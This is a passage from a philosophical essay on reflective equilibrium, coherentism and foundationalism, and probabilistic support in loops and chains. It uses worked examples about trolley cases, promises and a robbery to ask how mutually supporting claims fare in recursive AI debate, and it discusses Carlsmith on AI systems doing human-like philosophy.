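If Anna stops there, she has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which principles match a person's initial judgements with only minor corrections. Rawls thought that moral philosophers should go further and consider every principle they might plausibly come to accept, along with the philosophical arguments for each, even if this radically changes their sense of justice. He doubted that anyone could finish this task, so he compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals.

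The philosopher Norman Daniels did the most to develop this more ambitious version, called wide reflective equilibrium. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), he criticised the common picture of a moral theory as a set of judgements plus the principles that generate them. He argued that this picture makes it very hard to see how anyone could justify a theory without giving the judgements some privileged status. Daniels added background theories, for example about what a person is or what morality is for.

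A background theory helps only if it has some support of its own. Suppose Anna defends M with a theory that people are not resources for others to use. If her only reason for believing this theory is T, it adds nothing, because T already supported M. If she also believes it because of what she thinks about slavery and forced labour, M gains new support. Daniels made this a requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence constraint. He wanted to exclude principles that fit a set of judgements only by accident, much as scientists check a generalisation against neighbouring theories as well as the observations that suggested it. The philosopher Michael DePaul thought the requirement unnecessary, because a person who invented background beliefs to suit her judgements would not be following the method. But even a sincere person can count the same evidence twice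 without noticing, so a rule against it is still useful.

Background theories can also undermine a judgement. Rawls noted that people are especially likely to revise a judgement when they find an explanation of it that weakens their confidence, which philosophers call a debunking explanation. Peter Singer gave one for a difference in how people react to trolley cases. Most people accept diverting the trolley to save the five, but object to pushing a large man off a footbridge when that is the only way to save them. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider cases like the footbridge. Singer argued that our ancestors faced close-up violence for a very long time and evolved an emotional response to it, whereas people have been able to kill someone by diverting a trolley for only a century or two. He concluded that we should not rely on this difference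 in our reactions, because how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference.

Anna might accept a similar explanation of T. It would need some adjustment, because organ transplants are even more recent than trolleys. The explanation would have to be that she recoils from cutting into a living person, and that she would feel this whatever the surgeon's reasons. If she is convinced, the effects go well beyond T:

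1. She no longer has much reason to believe T on its own account.
2. M loses its advantage over U, because S fits both.
3. U loses its most troubling counterexample, so she finds it more credible.
4. Since U conflicts with M and T, her greater confidence in U gives her a further reason to doubt both.

She started with M, T and S, and may end up with U and S. She would still accept S, but would explain it by the number of lives saved instead of the difference between means and side effects. The debunking explanation was only about T, but it would also have led her to replace M with U.

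The shift might also stop early. A debunking explanation removes a reason for believing T without showing that T is false. If Anna's views about slavery still support M, she can infer T from M, which gives her a reason for T that does not depend on how she reacts to surgery. She can't defend T this way if she believed M only because of T, since M would then have no independent support. So she has to know what supported M to know how far the debunking should spread.

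U's supporters face a debunking argument too. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an online essay that works through the footbridge case in this way, points out that the urge to help as many people as possible may also have evolved for selfish reasons, because people who help others tend to get help in return. If Anna finds that convincing, she has to reconsider S.

### A formal model

Critics have complained for decades that reflective equilibrium is too vague to follow, or so permissive that it rules out very little. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) answers with a version that a computer can run. In this model, a person's view consists of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Both are drawn from a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical relations between them. The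 theory must be consistent. The commitments may contradict one another indirectly, but they cannot include both a sentence and its negation.

The model scores a view in three respects:

- **Account** measures how well the commitments match what the theory implies. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point. An implication on which the person has no view costs 0.3.
- **Systematicity** measures how much the theory implies with how few principles. A theory with a single principle gets full marks.
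- **Faithfulness** measures how many of the initial commitments survive. Dropping or denying one costs a point, but adding new commitments costs nothing.

Each score has the form 1 − x². For account and faithfulness, x is the total cost divided by the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Squaring x means that small mismatches hardly matter and large ones matter a lot. The overall score is a weighted sum,

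Z = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

where the weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1.

To revise her view, the person first keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z. She then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because the number of possible views is finite and every change raises Z. In one test, three of the four initial commitments followed from a single principle, and the fourth contradicted one of those three. The model adopted the principle, kept the three commitments and dropped the fourth.

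Beisbart and colleagues do not discuss U, M, T and S, but we can use their formulas to score the example. The model requires strict implications, so M here includes Anna's extra belief about when saving five lives justifies a death. M then implies T and S, while U implies S and the negations of M and T. Suppose Anna is initially drawn to all four claims. Each of her two consistent positions has a single principle and commitments that match its implications exactly, so both get the maximum score for account and systematicity and differ only in faithfulness.

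If she keeps M, T and S, she denies one of her four initial commitments, and her faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. If she keeps U and S, she denies two, and it is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. With the weights above, the total scores are 0.994 and 0.975, and no other position beats the first. In this model, debunking T means deleting it from the initial commitments and scoring both positions again:

| Initial commitments | Score for M, T and S | Score for U and S |
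|---|---|---|
| U, M, T and S | 0.994 | 0.975 |
| U, M and S, after debunking T | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| U and S, if M depended on T | 0.994 | 1 |

Debunking T produces a tie, which the model breaks at random. If Anna had believed M only because of T, M should be deleted too, and U wins. This agrees with the informal reasoning about where the support for M came from. But somebody has to decide to delete M, because the model does not record why Anna held it. The model also can't make her slightly less confident of T, since all commitments count equally. Beisbart and colleagues say weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, and that they left them out for simplicity.

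The model does not always find the best view. In 500 runs with random initial commitments on a list of seven sentences, it reached a top-scoring view 95% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights instead, the model reached a top-scoring view in 88% of another 500 runs. It can miss because each step changes either the theory or the commitments, and sometimes an improvement would require changing both at once. Each step also compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, far more than a person does when she changes her mind about one thing.

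Some critics say that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because it leaves people close to where they started. In the model, how close they stay depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and the literature on the method gives little guidance on what that weight should be. Beisbart and colleagues consider several answers, including that the right weights vary with the topic or that people may choose their own. If people may choose, the method covers more of the ways they actually change their minds but gives them less advice.

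The model covers only narrow equilibrium, although background theories could be included through the fixed logical relations. Within those limits, it shows that the method can be stated consistently, contrary to the objection that nobody could do so. It does not settle whether a high score is any evidence of truth.

### Is the method coherentist?

In the scored example, both positions were perfectly coherent, so coherence alone gave Anna no reason to prefer one to the other. Only her initial commitments favoured one over the other, so if the method favours M, T and S, it must give those commitments some weight of their own.

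According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium as coherentist, but some, including Roger Ebertz, see a modest foundationalism in it. The case for foundationalism starts from considered judgements, which count for something simply because the person reflecting makes them with care. A principle, however elegant, counts only if it fits those judgements and she finds it convincing. Catherine Elgin, who defends reflective equilibrium as a general account of justification, holds that coherence must be backed by initially credible commitments, since people can also make their beliefs fit together by ignoring whatever doesn't suit them.

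The case for coherentism starts from the fact that people can revise any of their beliefs, but this shows only that strict foundationalism is wrong about the method. DePaul pointed out that the method has no place for the unrevisable beliefs of traditional foundationalism. He also wanted it to allow radical changes of mind, as when someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to reject most of what she used to believe. Moderate foundationalists already accept that people can revise basic beliefs, so they can accept such moral conversions too.

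A better argument for coherentism is that considered judgements get their weight from other beliefs. Anna trusts T partly because she believes she was calm and well informed when she considered it, and had nothing to gain. David Brink argued similarly that moral beliefs need support from beliefs about their reliability. The debunking of T seems to confirm this, because T lost its weight when Anna changed her mind about where it came from.

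A moderate foundationalist can reply that, in the example of the red disc, learning about the lamp defeats a person's belief about the colour, but this doesn't show that her belief rested on a belief that there was no such lamp. She may never have thought about lamps. In the same way, a debunking explanation can defeat T even if T never depended on a theory of its origins, so the debunking fits both interpretations. Which interpretation is right depends on whether a person with no views about her own reliability could still have some reason to believe T. Brink's argument implies that she could not. That seems too strict, because children can apparently have good reasons to think that cruelty is wrong before they have any opinion about how they know it.

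Someone can also respect initial commitments without treating them as credible. Beisbart and colleagues mention that faithfulness to them may just keep a person on the same topic. If Anna replaced all her judgements about harm with a coherent theory of etiquette, she would no longer be addressing the question she began with. A coherentist can accept faithfulness for this reason. But the need to stay on topic explains only why Anna should not drop all her commitments, not why she should prefer M, T and S to U and S, since both are views about when it is permissible to kill.

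Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, also argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Jeff McMahan tests and revises moral intuitions but, according to an earlier version of the Encyclopedia's entry, treats them as foundations that further argument can defeat. In any case, foundationalists can use narrow equilibrium. Margaret Holmgren explained in *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium* (1989) that Daniels associated it with a sophisticated moral intuitionist, who looks for the principles that best systematise her judgements.

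Weak foundationalism, as BonJour described it, fits the example best. T and S have some justification before Anna has a theory, and they have more once M explains them. Not every defender of the method would accept this interpretation. Daniels presented the method as a coherence account of justification, and Goodman said agreement was all the justification either side needed.

For recursive debate, the choice between these interpretations matters more to whether a judge can assess a claim in isolation than to whether support runs one way. M and T support each other on both interpretations, so neither belongs below the other in a tree. If T has some credibility of its own, a judge who saw only T could try to estimate that credibility, as long as nobody treated her estimate as the final verdict on T. She would have nothing to estimate if all of T's credibility came from Anna's other beliefs.

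### Reflection by AI systems

Some alignment researchers want AI systems to be able to reason this way. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith connects this ability with out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. He compares people's existing intuitions and practices, which cover familiar cases, to training data. People use philosophy to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, typically by going back and forth between intuitions and a more systematic account.

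Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Advanced AI systems will be able to influence people in ways that nobody has yet had to judge, and perhaps that people cannot follow. To avoid manipulating anyone, a system has to extend the concept to those cases as people would want. Carlsmith doubts that there is always an objectively correct way to do this, so he calls the goal "human-like" philosophy, without assuming that it is also the right philosophy. He expects highly capable systems to understand how people would reflect, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to reflect that way themselves. Training this disposition may be unusually hard because ethical judgments can't be checked against outcomes as forecasts can.

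He also limits the claim. People can recognise the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour, such as killing people or lying about one's motives, without subtle philosophy. An AI system that is unsure about a hard case can often ask. People also often get philosophical questions wrong without permanent harm. His argument is strongest for concepts like manipulation, where an early mistake could affect people's ability to notice and correct later ones.

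A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suspected that building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy would be a mistake, but noted that Carlsmith had only called the process typical. The commenter listed several critics of the method, including McMahan, who gives a foundationalist account of moral justification. Training an AI system to treat reflective equilibrium as the only way to do philosophy would mean siding against these critics.

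It is also unclear whose reflection the systems should imitate. Carlsmith accepts that people may extend the same values differently, even after careful thought. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members were all certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

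*A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* accepts such disagreement and suggests that AI developers train systems on a more coherent version of their own individual morality. It also recommends debate between AI systems because this allows deliberation in the style of reflective equilibrium. Free-form debate plausibly does allow this, since a judge could accept M, hear one side debunk T, and then reconsider M. In a recursive debate, the players would no longer be debating M once they chose to dispute T.

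## What is lost when mutual support is cut into a tree?

Claims that support each other, like Anna's M and T, do not fit neatly into a tree. A broken promise is a simpler example. Tom promised his dying uncle that he would water his roses, then let them die, and nobody ever found out. The judgement that Tom did wrong is a reason to accept the principle that breaking a promise is wrong even if nobody finds out, and the principle in turn explains the judgement.

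In a recursive debate, Alice claims that Tom did wrong and gives the principle as her reason. Bob disputes the principle. Alice defends it by pointing to Tom's case, and Bob disputes the judgement about Tom. This returns them to Alice's original claim, and they could repeat the cycle forever without reaching anything the judge can decide.

*Infinite Cycles and the Graphical Approach to Epistemic Justification* (2019) helps to explain why Alice and Bob make no progress. The paper draws a "support graph" for a belief, which contains the belief, the beliefs that support it, the beliefs that support those, and so on. If there are no loops, each supporting belief has a smaller support graph than the belief it supports, so debaters who move down a level have less left to argue about. But beliefs on the same loop share the same support graph, so when Alice and Bob move from Tom to the principle,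 they have just as much left to argue about as before.

A round limit would end the debate, but the judge would have to decide whichever claim was in dispute at the end of the last round. That would be the principle after one round, Tom's case after two, and the principle again after three. Alice could instead avoid the circle by never using a claim twice, but then some claims would lose support they actually have. If she used a claim again as though it were new, the judge would count the evidence for it twice.

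### Why circles of reasons look worse than they are

When philosophers draw an arrow from one belief to another, they may mean that the first supports the second, or that justification flows from the first to the second, so that the second is justified because the first is. Berker thinks it is important to separate these meanings. If I believe that I will live forever, this supports my belief that I will live for another two hundred years, since the second belief follows from the first. But no justification flows between them, because I am not justified in believing either.

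Holistic coherentists accept that beliefs can support one another but deny that justification flows from one belief to the next, so loops of support are not a problem for their theory. A recursive debate, however, passes verdicts up the tree from the leaves. This works like a flow and needs a starting point, so a loop can stall the debate even if nothing is wrong with the claims in it.

Berker also distinguishes independent support, which each of several beliefs gives by itself, from joint support, which they give only together. Suppose Maria wakes up on holiday, unsure what day it is, and considers three claims:

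- The bakery closes on Mondays.
- Today is Monday.
- The bakery is closed today.

Any two of these claims support the third, but one alone may give little support to either of the others. Maria can't infer what day it is from the bakery's opening hours unless she also knows whether the bakery is closed. Berker calls a set like this an entwined triad. In a circular triad, each claim supports the next on its own.

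He agrees with the critics that a circular triad cannot justify anything. His argument is that if A supports B, then the falsity of B plausibly supports the falsity of A. So whenever three claims support each other in a circle, their denials do too, in the opposite order, and the circle gives no more reason to accept the claims than to deny them all. The argument fails against Maria's three claims, because if the bakery turns out to be open, she can infer that at least one of the other two claims is false, but not which one.

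This difference disappears when philosophers merge a claim's supporters into one belief, such as "the bakery closes on Mondays and today is Monday", so that the regress becomes a single line. Any coherentist structure then looks like a circular triad, the kind that deserves the criticism. Recursive debate has a similar effect when it follows a single path through the tree.

Joint support is especially easy to lose this way. Suppose Maria thinks she can see from her window that the bakery's shutters are down. A debate begins with the claim that the bakery is closed today, and Bob chooses to dispute that today is Monday. Alice cannot appeal to the closed bakery without arguing in a circle. She can still cite the opening hours, but they are evidence about the day only if she can add that the bakery is closed. A judge who has to decide what day it is will therefore ignore the shutters, although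 they are good evidence when combined with the opening hours.

This can happen even when the judge decides a leaf by looking. According to Berker, a coherentist can say that the experience of a red-looking disc supports the belief that the disc is red only together with other beliefs, such as the belief that the lighting is normal. Those beliefs need support too, so the experience adds some support but doesn't end the regress.

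Berker acknowledges that joint support does not guarantee justification. Any two of the following claims logically imply the third: "I will live forever and there are infinitely many primes", "there are infinitely many primes and my son's favourite colour is red", and "my son's favourite colour is red and I will live forever". Nobody could justify a belief in immortality by believing all three. Berker thinks the best remedy is to consider how beliefs conflict as well as how they support each other.

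### Counting the same evidence twice

There is a good reason to stop Alice from arguing in a circle, and some arithmetic about Tom makes it clear. Suppose the judge has some evidence about each claim that does not depend on the other. This evidence alone would give the principle a probability of 0.5 and the judgement a probability of 0.6. The judge also thinks the two claims fit together, so she gives three times as much weight to the possibilities in which they are both true or both false as to those in which they differ:

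| Principle | Judgement | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.45 |
| True | False | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.10 |
| False | True | 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.15 |
| False | False | 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.30 |

The weights add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives the probabilities. The principle is true in the first two rows, so its probability is now 0.55. The judgement is true in the first and third rows, so its probability stays at 0.60. The separate evidence about the principle was evenly balanced, so it gave no reason to change the judgement's probability.

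Now suppose Alice argues that the principle is more likely than not, since it has a probability of 0.55, and that this is a further reason to think Tom did wrong. If the judge treats the 0.55 as fresh evidence, she calculates:

- for the judgement: 0.6 × (0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1) = 1.26
- against it: 0.4 × (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 3) = 0.76

The probability that Tom did wrong rises to 1.26/2.02, or about 0.62, even though the judge has learned nothing new about Tom or about promises. The principle got above 0.5 only because of the judgement about Tom, so using the principle to support that judgement counts the judgement as evidence for itself.

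The error is small here, and it stays small if the judge always starts from her separate evidence about each claim and then adds the latest figure for the other. The two probabilities then settle at about 0.57 and 0.63. If she adds each new figure to the previous total, both probabilities keep rising towards 1. Two people can make the same mistake when each becomes more confident because the other has.

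### Messages that do not go back to their sender

The computer scientist Judea Pearl described a way to avoid this in 1986. Each claim in a network sends its neighbours messages about how likely those neighbours are to be true. Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, explains that a message from claim X to claim Y should contain only information that X has and Y lacks. X combines its own evidence with the messages from all its neighbours except Y, then adjusts the result for how strongly X and Y fit together.

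In Tom's case, the judgement's message to the principle is based on its 0.6 and raises the principle to 0.55. The principle's message to the judgement uses only its original 0.5, because the extra 0.05 came from the judgement, so the judgement stays at 0.60. Both figures agree with the table. The procedure also works with more claims. If A is connected to B, and B to C, then B passes A's evidence to C and C's evidence to A, but never returns A's evidence to A.

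Pearl proved that the messages give the right probabilities whenever there is only one path between any two claims, so a tree can handle two claims that support each other. Recursive debate, however, sends verdicts only up the tree. A debate that starts with the principle and treats the judgement as a leaf can correctly give the principle a probability of 0.55. If the debate starts with the judgement instead, the principle is the leaf, and a judge who sees it alone gives it 0.50, which no message back down the tree corrects to 0.55.

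This may not matter to someone who only wants an answer to the original question. But a judge who has to give a definite verdict on a leaf might decide differently at 0.55 than at 0.50.

### Three claims in a loop

Larger loops cause more serious trouble. Recall the three claims about John and the robbery: he was at the scene, he owns the right type of gun, and he deposited a large sum the next day. Suppose the separate evidence for each claim gives it a probability of 0.6, and that each pair fits together with the same weight of three to one. There are now two paths between any two claims, one direct and one through the third claim. The probabilities depend on how the judge combines the evidence:

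| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Judge each claim alone | 0.60 for each |
| Debate one claim, using the other two as leaves | 0.69 for the claim debated, 0.60 for the leaves |
| Consider all three claims and all their connections at once | 0.72 for each |
| Pass messages around the loop until they settle | 0.76 for each |

The correct figure is 0.72. A judge who looks at each claim without its neighbours gets a lower figure. A tree with two leaves gives a closer figure, but it still omits the connection between the leaves.

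The tree also makes the verdict depend on which claim comes first. Suppose the judge accepts any claim with a probability above 0.65. If the debate starts with the claim that John was at the scene, she accepts that claim but not that he owned the gun or made the deposit. If it starts with the claim that he owned the gun, she accepts only that claim. The evidence is the same whichever claim comes first, and she would accept all three if she considered them together.

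Prover-estimator debate can correct part of this, because Bob's joint distribution can reflect how well the gun and the deposit fit together. Suppose he therefore gives the gun a probability of 0.72, and Alice chooses the gun for the next round. A judge who sees only the evidence about the gun has reason to give it at most 0.60. Bob then looks overconfident, although he used the evidence correctly.

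Passing messages around the loop has the opposite fault. Evidence for the claim about the scene goes to the claim about the gun, then to the claim about the deposit, and then back to the claim about the scene. The rule against returning a message to its sender doesn't prevent this, because the evidence returns through a different claim. In this example, the loop raises all three probabilities to 0.76, so a judge who required 0.75 before accepting a claim would wrongly accept all three.

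Weiss explains the error by "unwrapping" the loop into a tree. The gun and the deposit are below the scene, a second copy of the deposit is below the gun, a second copy of the gun is below the deposit, and further copies of all three claims follow. Passing messages around the loop gives the right probabilities for this longer tree, in which each copy counts as having its own evidence. An AI debater that kept reusing the same claims would produce a similar tree. Each step might look reasonable to the judge, who could not tell from that step alone that she had already counted the evidence.

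But the damage can be limited. Weiss proved that in a simple loop of claims that are each either true or false, every claim's probability ends up on the correct side of 0.5, because the messages exaggerate all the evidence equally. He also showed how to recover the correct probabilities from how quickly the messages settle. Engineers use a similar procedure to correct transmission errors with "turbo codes", and it works very well even though the codes' networks contain many loops.

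That success does not make the method safe for arguments in general. Weiss's guarantee for true-or-false claims covers only arguments with a single loop, and four claims that all support one another form seven loops. The judge could avoid loops by grouping connected claims and assessing them together, but she would then have to consider more claims at once.

### When the leaf stops mattering

The messages in the robbery example settle because distant copies of the claims matter less and less. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, found the same pattern in chains of reasons. In one of their examples, a claim has a probability of 0.9 if the reason for it is true and 0.3 if the reason is false. They originally apply these numbers to probabilities of probabilities, but they prove that ordinary chains of reasons have the same structure. If the reason has probability p, the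 probability of the claim is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

Changing p by some amount therefore changes the probability of the claim by only 0.6 times as much. If the reason rests on another reason in the same way, the effect shrinks by 0.6 again. The table shows what happens to the top claim when a leaf at the end of such a chain is certainly false or certainly true:

| Steps between claim and leaf | Leaf false | Leaf true |
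|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.752 |

After ten steps, whether the leaf is true makes almost no difference to the probability of the top claim. That probability is close to 0.75 either way, and it would be exactly 0.75 if the chain never ended. It doesn't fall to zero, as C. I. Lewis argued it would in an endless chain of merely probable reasons, because a claim can be true even when the reason for it is false. Here, a claim whose reason is false is still true 30% of the time, and that possibility adds to the probability at every step.

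The leaf matters over a longer chain if the links are stronger. Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine a bacterium called Barbara, who has a 99% chance of having some trait if her mother had it and a 4% chance if her mother did not. With one generation between Barbara and her earliest known ancestor, raising the ancestor's chance of having the trait from 70% to 95% raises Barbara's from 71% to about 94%. With a hundred generations between them, the same change raises Barbara's chance only from 79.9% to 80.1%.

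This is a problem for recursive debates about matters that are only probable. Suppose Alice and Bob argue through ten such steps, and Bob proves that Alice's last claim is false. He has shown that her argument contained a mistake, and may deserve to win, but the judge has learned very little about the original question. If the links are as weak as 0.9 and 0.3, the quality of the steps matters far more than the truth of the leaf, which is what the judge checks.

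Mathematical debates can avoid this. In the prime-counting game, if everything else Alice has said is right, her total is right exactly when the disputed part is right. The two probabilities are then 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, so the leaf's influence does not shrink even after twenty rounds. Atkinson and Peijnenburg found that the foundation keeps some influence in an endless chain only if the links approach this perfect dependence quickly enough. Recursive debate works best when a claim is true if all its sub-claims are true and false if any of them is false.

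Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that, because influence fades, people can also stop giving reasons when further ones would make too little difference to matter. With the first set of numbers, a judge who wants to know the probability of the top claim to within one percentage point can stop after nine steps, whatever the later reasons are. She has to trust the numbers that connect the reasons, but she does not have to find the ninth reason obvious, though a foundationalist might expect her to.

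### Loops that settle

A chain of reasons can also close into a loop. *Justification by Infinite Loops* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2010) showed that such a loop can give every claim in it a definite probability. If each claim has probability 0.9 when the claim supporting it is true and 0.3 when that claim is false, then each claim's probability p satisfies p = 0.3 + 0.6p. So p is 0.75 whatever the length of the loop, and no claim needs a separate starting probability.

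*Fading Foundations* gives a loop of three claims about someone called Peter: he has read parts of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, he is a philosopher, and he knows that Kant defended the synthetic a priori (roughly, informative truths that we can know without experience). The links have different strengths. For instance, Peter has certainly read parts of the book if he is a philosopher, but there is only a 10% chance that he has if he is not. Together the links fix the probabilities of the three claims at about 0.71, 0.68 and 0.68.

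This loop is harmless, although going round the robbery loop gave the wrong answer, because the numbers mean different things. In the table about Tom, the principle has a probability of 0.75 if the judgement is true and 0.25 if it is false. The judgement has a probability of about 0.82 if the principle is true and 0.33 if it is false. These four figures already include all the evidence about both claims. They are consistent only with probabilities of 0.55 for the principle and 0.60 for the judgement, and repeating the calculation does not change these. Earlier, the judge counted the evidence twice because she treated the 0.55 as new information.

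The figures also have to be consistent. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that a loop of two claims has four such conditional probabilities, but three numbers are enough to specify how probable the two claims are, separately and together. So a judge who estimated all four independently could easily contradict herself.

The shape of the loop also gives no reason to believe the claims in it. Suppose each claim has probability 0.9 if the claim supporting it is true and 0.3 if that claim is false. The denials then form a loop too, with the numbers 0.7 and 0.1. The claims settle at 0.75 and their denials at 0.25, a difference that a circular triad could not produce. But if the original numbers were 0.7 and 0.3, the claims and their denials would all settle at 0.5. The claims are more probable than their denials only when the conditional probabilities favour them.

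Atkinson and Peijnenburg regard probabilistic support as necessary for justification but not sufficient. In a fairy tale, the power to turn princes into frogs could pass from mother to daughter with the same probabilities as Barbara's trait. The calculation would be just as correct, but nobody would be justified in believing the result. They answer that the probabilities about bacteria, unlike those in the fairy tale, come from observation and experiment.

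A foundationalist can accept all of this by treating the conditional probabilities as the foundations, or as resting on further foundations. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that the results about endless chains are consistent with foundationalism. Atkinson and Peijnenburg do not mind being called foundationalists if this means only that knowledge must make contact with the world. Their mathematics shows that the claims in a chain or loop can have definite probabilities without a starting point that is certain or independently probable, but it does not show that coherence alone can justify a belief.

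A judge could use these results only if she could estimate the conditional probabilities well. She cannot find out by experiment how probable it is that secret promise-breaking is always wrong, given that it was wrong in Tom's case. She has to decide how much one case supports a general rule, and people who disagree about the rule will often disagree about this too.

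## Can a judge check the coherence of a whole position piece by piece?

Recursive debate might cope with mutual support if Alice claimed that one position is more coherent than another, instead of claiming that M is true. A position here is a set of principles together with the case judgements and background claims that go with them. M and T support each other in a loop, but the claim that M explains T well is not part of that loop, so a judge may be able to assess it without deciding whether M or T is true. If the coherence of a position depends only on small facts like this one, the debaters can put those facts at the leaves of an ordinary tree. No published work seems to set out this reply in full, although its parts come from well-known work in epistemology and computer science.

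### Coherentism with foundations

In *The Raft and the Pyramid* (1980), Sosa thinks justification works like other kinds of evaluation. A car is good because of other features, such as using little fuel and seldom breaking down, so an exact copy must be equally good. Likewise, a justified belief is justified because of facts about its content and where it came from, so any belief exactly like it in those respects is justified too. Sosa uses the name formal foundationalism for the view that facts of some other kind determine which beliefs are justified. The view comes in grades, from the claim that such facts exist to the claim that a simple theory can specify them.

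Coherentism can reach the highest grade, since it says that a belief is justified if and only if it belongs to a coherent and comprehensive system. Sosa says this holds only if the concept of coherence is fairly simple and is defined without appealing to justification, in terms of things like explanation, probability and logical implication.

A holistic coherentist can accept all of this, because none of it makes any belief basic. Sosa agrees that holistic coherentists still have a real disagreement with those he calls substantive foundationalists, who think that some justification comes from outside the relations among beliefs, such as from experience. Hasan notes in *The Structure of Justification* that it is hard to find a single sense of "foundational belief" that defines the whole debate, which may be why philosophers can describe the same theory as either coherentist or foundationalist.

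In a debate about coherence, though, the judge has to form an opinion about how well claims cohere. An ordinary believer's beliefs can be coherent without her having any such opinion. Sosa points out that a coherentist should not require one, because it would have to be justified by its own coherence with the believer's other beliefs, which would require a further justified opinion, and so on into "a quicksand of endless depth". When the judge decides at a leaf that M explains T well, she accepts that belief without further argument from the debaters. The debate therefore still has stopping points, but they are now her beliefs about how claims relate, and she no longer has to treat M or T as a stopping point.

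### Coherence as a sum

To divide coherence among the leaves of a tree, the debaters need a definition of it. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, supply one. They start with a finite set of elements, which can be claims. Some pairs of claims fit together, for example because one explains the other, and some pairs conflict. Each pair of either kind has a constraint weight, a number for how strongly the two claims fit or conflict. A person then divides the claims into those she accepts and those she rejects. She satisfies a fit by accepting both claims or rejecting both, and a conflict by accepting one and rejecting the other. The coherence of her position, W, is the total weight of the constraints that she satisfies:

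W = (weights of all fits between claims on the same side) + (weights of all conflicts between claims on opposite sides)

The textbook chapter *Coherence* writes the score as a sum over pairs in the same way. Thagard and Verbeurgt apply the definition to about a dozen kinds of problem, including reflective equilibrium in logic and ethics. One of their examples is the sentence "the pen is in the bank", which could be about a writing tool in a financial institution or an animal enclosure beside a river. The reader picks the pair of meanings that fit best with each other and with the context, rather than settling one word before the other.

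They also distinguish three kinds of coherence problem by how much weight a claim can have before anyone counts its fit with others. In a pure coherence problem, no claim is favoured at the start. In a foundational one, the favoured claims are accepted outright. In a discriminating one, the favoured claims have an advantage but can still be rejected if they fit badly with everything else. Considered judgements in reflective equilibrium belong to the discriminating kind. The simplest way to include them is to give each claim a number for its initial credibility and add that number to the score of any position that accepts the claim.

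Anna's four claims make a small test case. U is the claim that we should maximise welfare, M that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect, T that the surgeon acts wrongly, and S that diverting the trolley is permissible. The weights below are invented. M has no initial credibility because Anna adopted it only to explain her judgements.

| Constraint or credibility | Weight | Accept M, T and S | Accept U and S |
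|---|---|---|---|
| M fits T | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| M fits S | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| U fits S | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| U conflicts with T | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| U conflicts with M | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credibility of T | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Credibility of S | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credibility of U | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **14** | **13** |

Both positions score 3 points on the first row because someone who holds U and S rejects both M and T. No position can score the full 17, and none of the other fourteen ways to divide the claims scores more than 12.

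Suppose a debunking argument convinces Anna that her reaction to the surgeon is worthless as evidence, so that T's initial credibility falls to 0. Accepting M, T and S then scores 12, while accepting U and S still scores 13. Accepting U and S now wins, even though the constraints haven't changed.

Half of the rows are the same for both positions, so they cancel out. That leaves 2 plus T's credibility on one side and 2 + 1 on the other. M, T and S win if T's credibility is above 1, lose if it is below 1, and tie if it is 1. If Alice and Bob agree on the other numbers, their dispute about four claims has narrowed to how much weight to give one contested intuition. An argument like Singer's, about where such an intuition comes from, bears directly on that weight.

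In an ordinary recursive debate, the judge at the leaf would have to say whether T is true without seeing anything else. Here she only has to say how much T should count before its fit with other claims is considered. According to weak foundationalism, that question makes sense for a single judgement. She may still find it hard to answer, because if she has believed M for years, her confidence in T may already include the support that M gives it. The 3 points for their fit would then count that support again.

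The example also shows why the model needs initial credibility. Without it, both positions would score 10, and so would the reverse of each, accepting U alone and accepting M and T alone. Each constraint depends only on whether two claims are on the same side, so swapping everything accepted with everything rejected never changes the score. Fit between claims can divide them into two groups, but something else has to determine which group to believe. If T's credibility does this, and T has it independently of Anna's other beliefs, the model is substantively foundationalist in Sosa's sense. Such credibility is also hard to reconcile with his condition that coherence be free of evaluative ideas, because giving T a credibility of 2 is already a judgment about how well justified it is.

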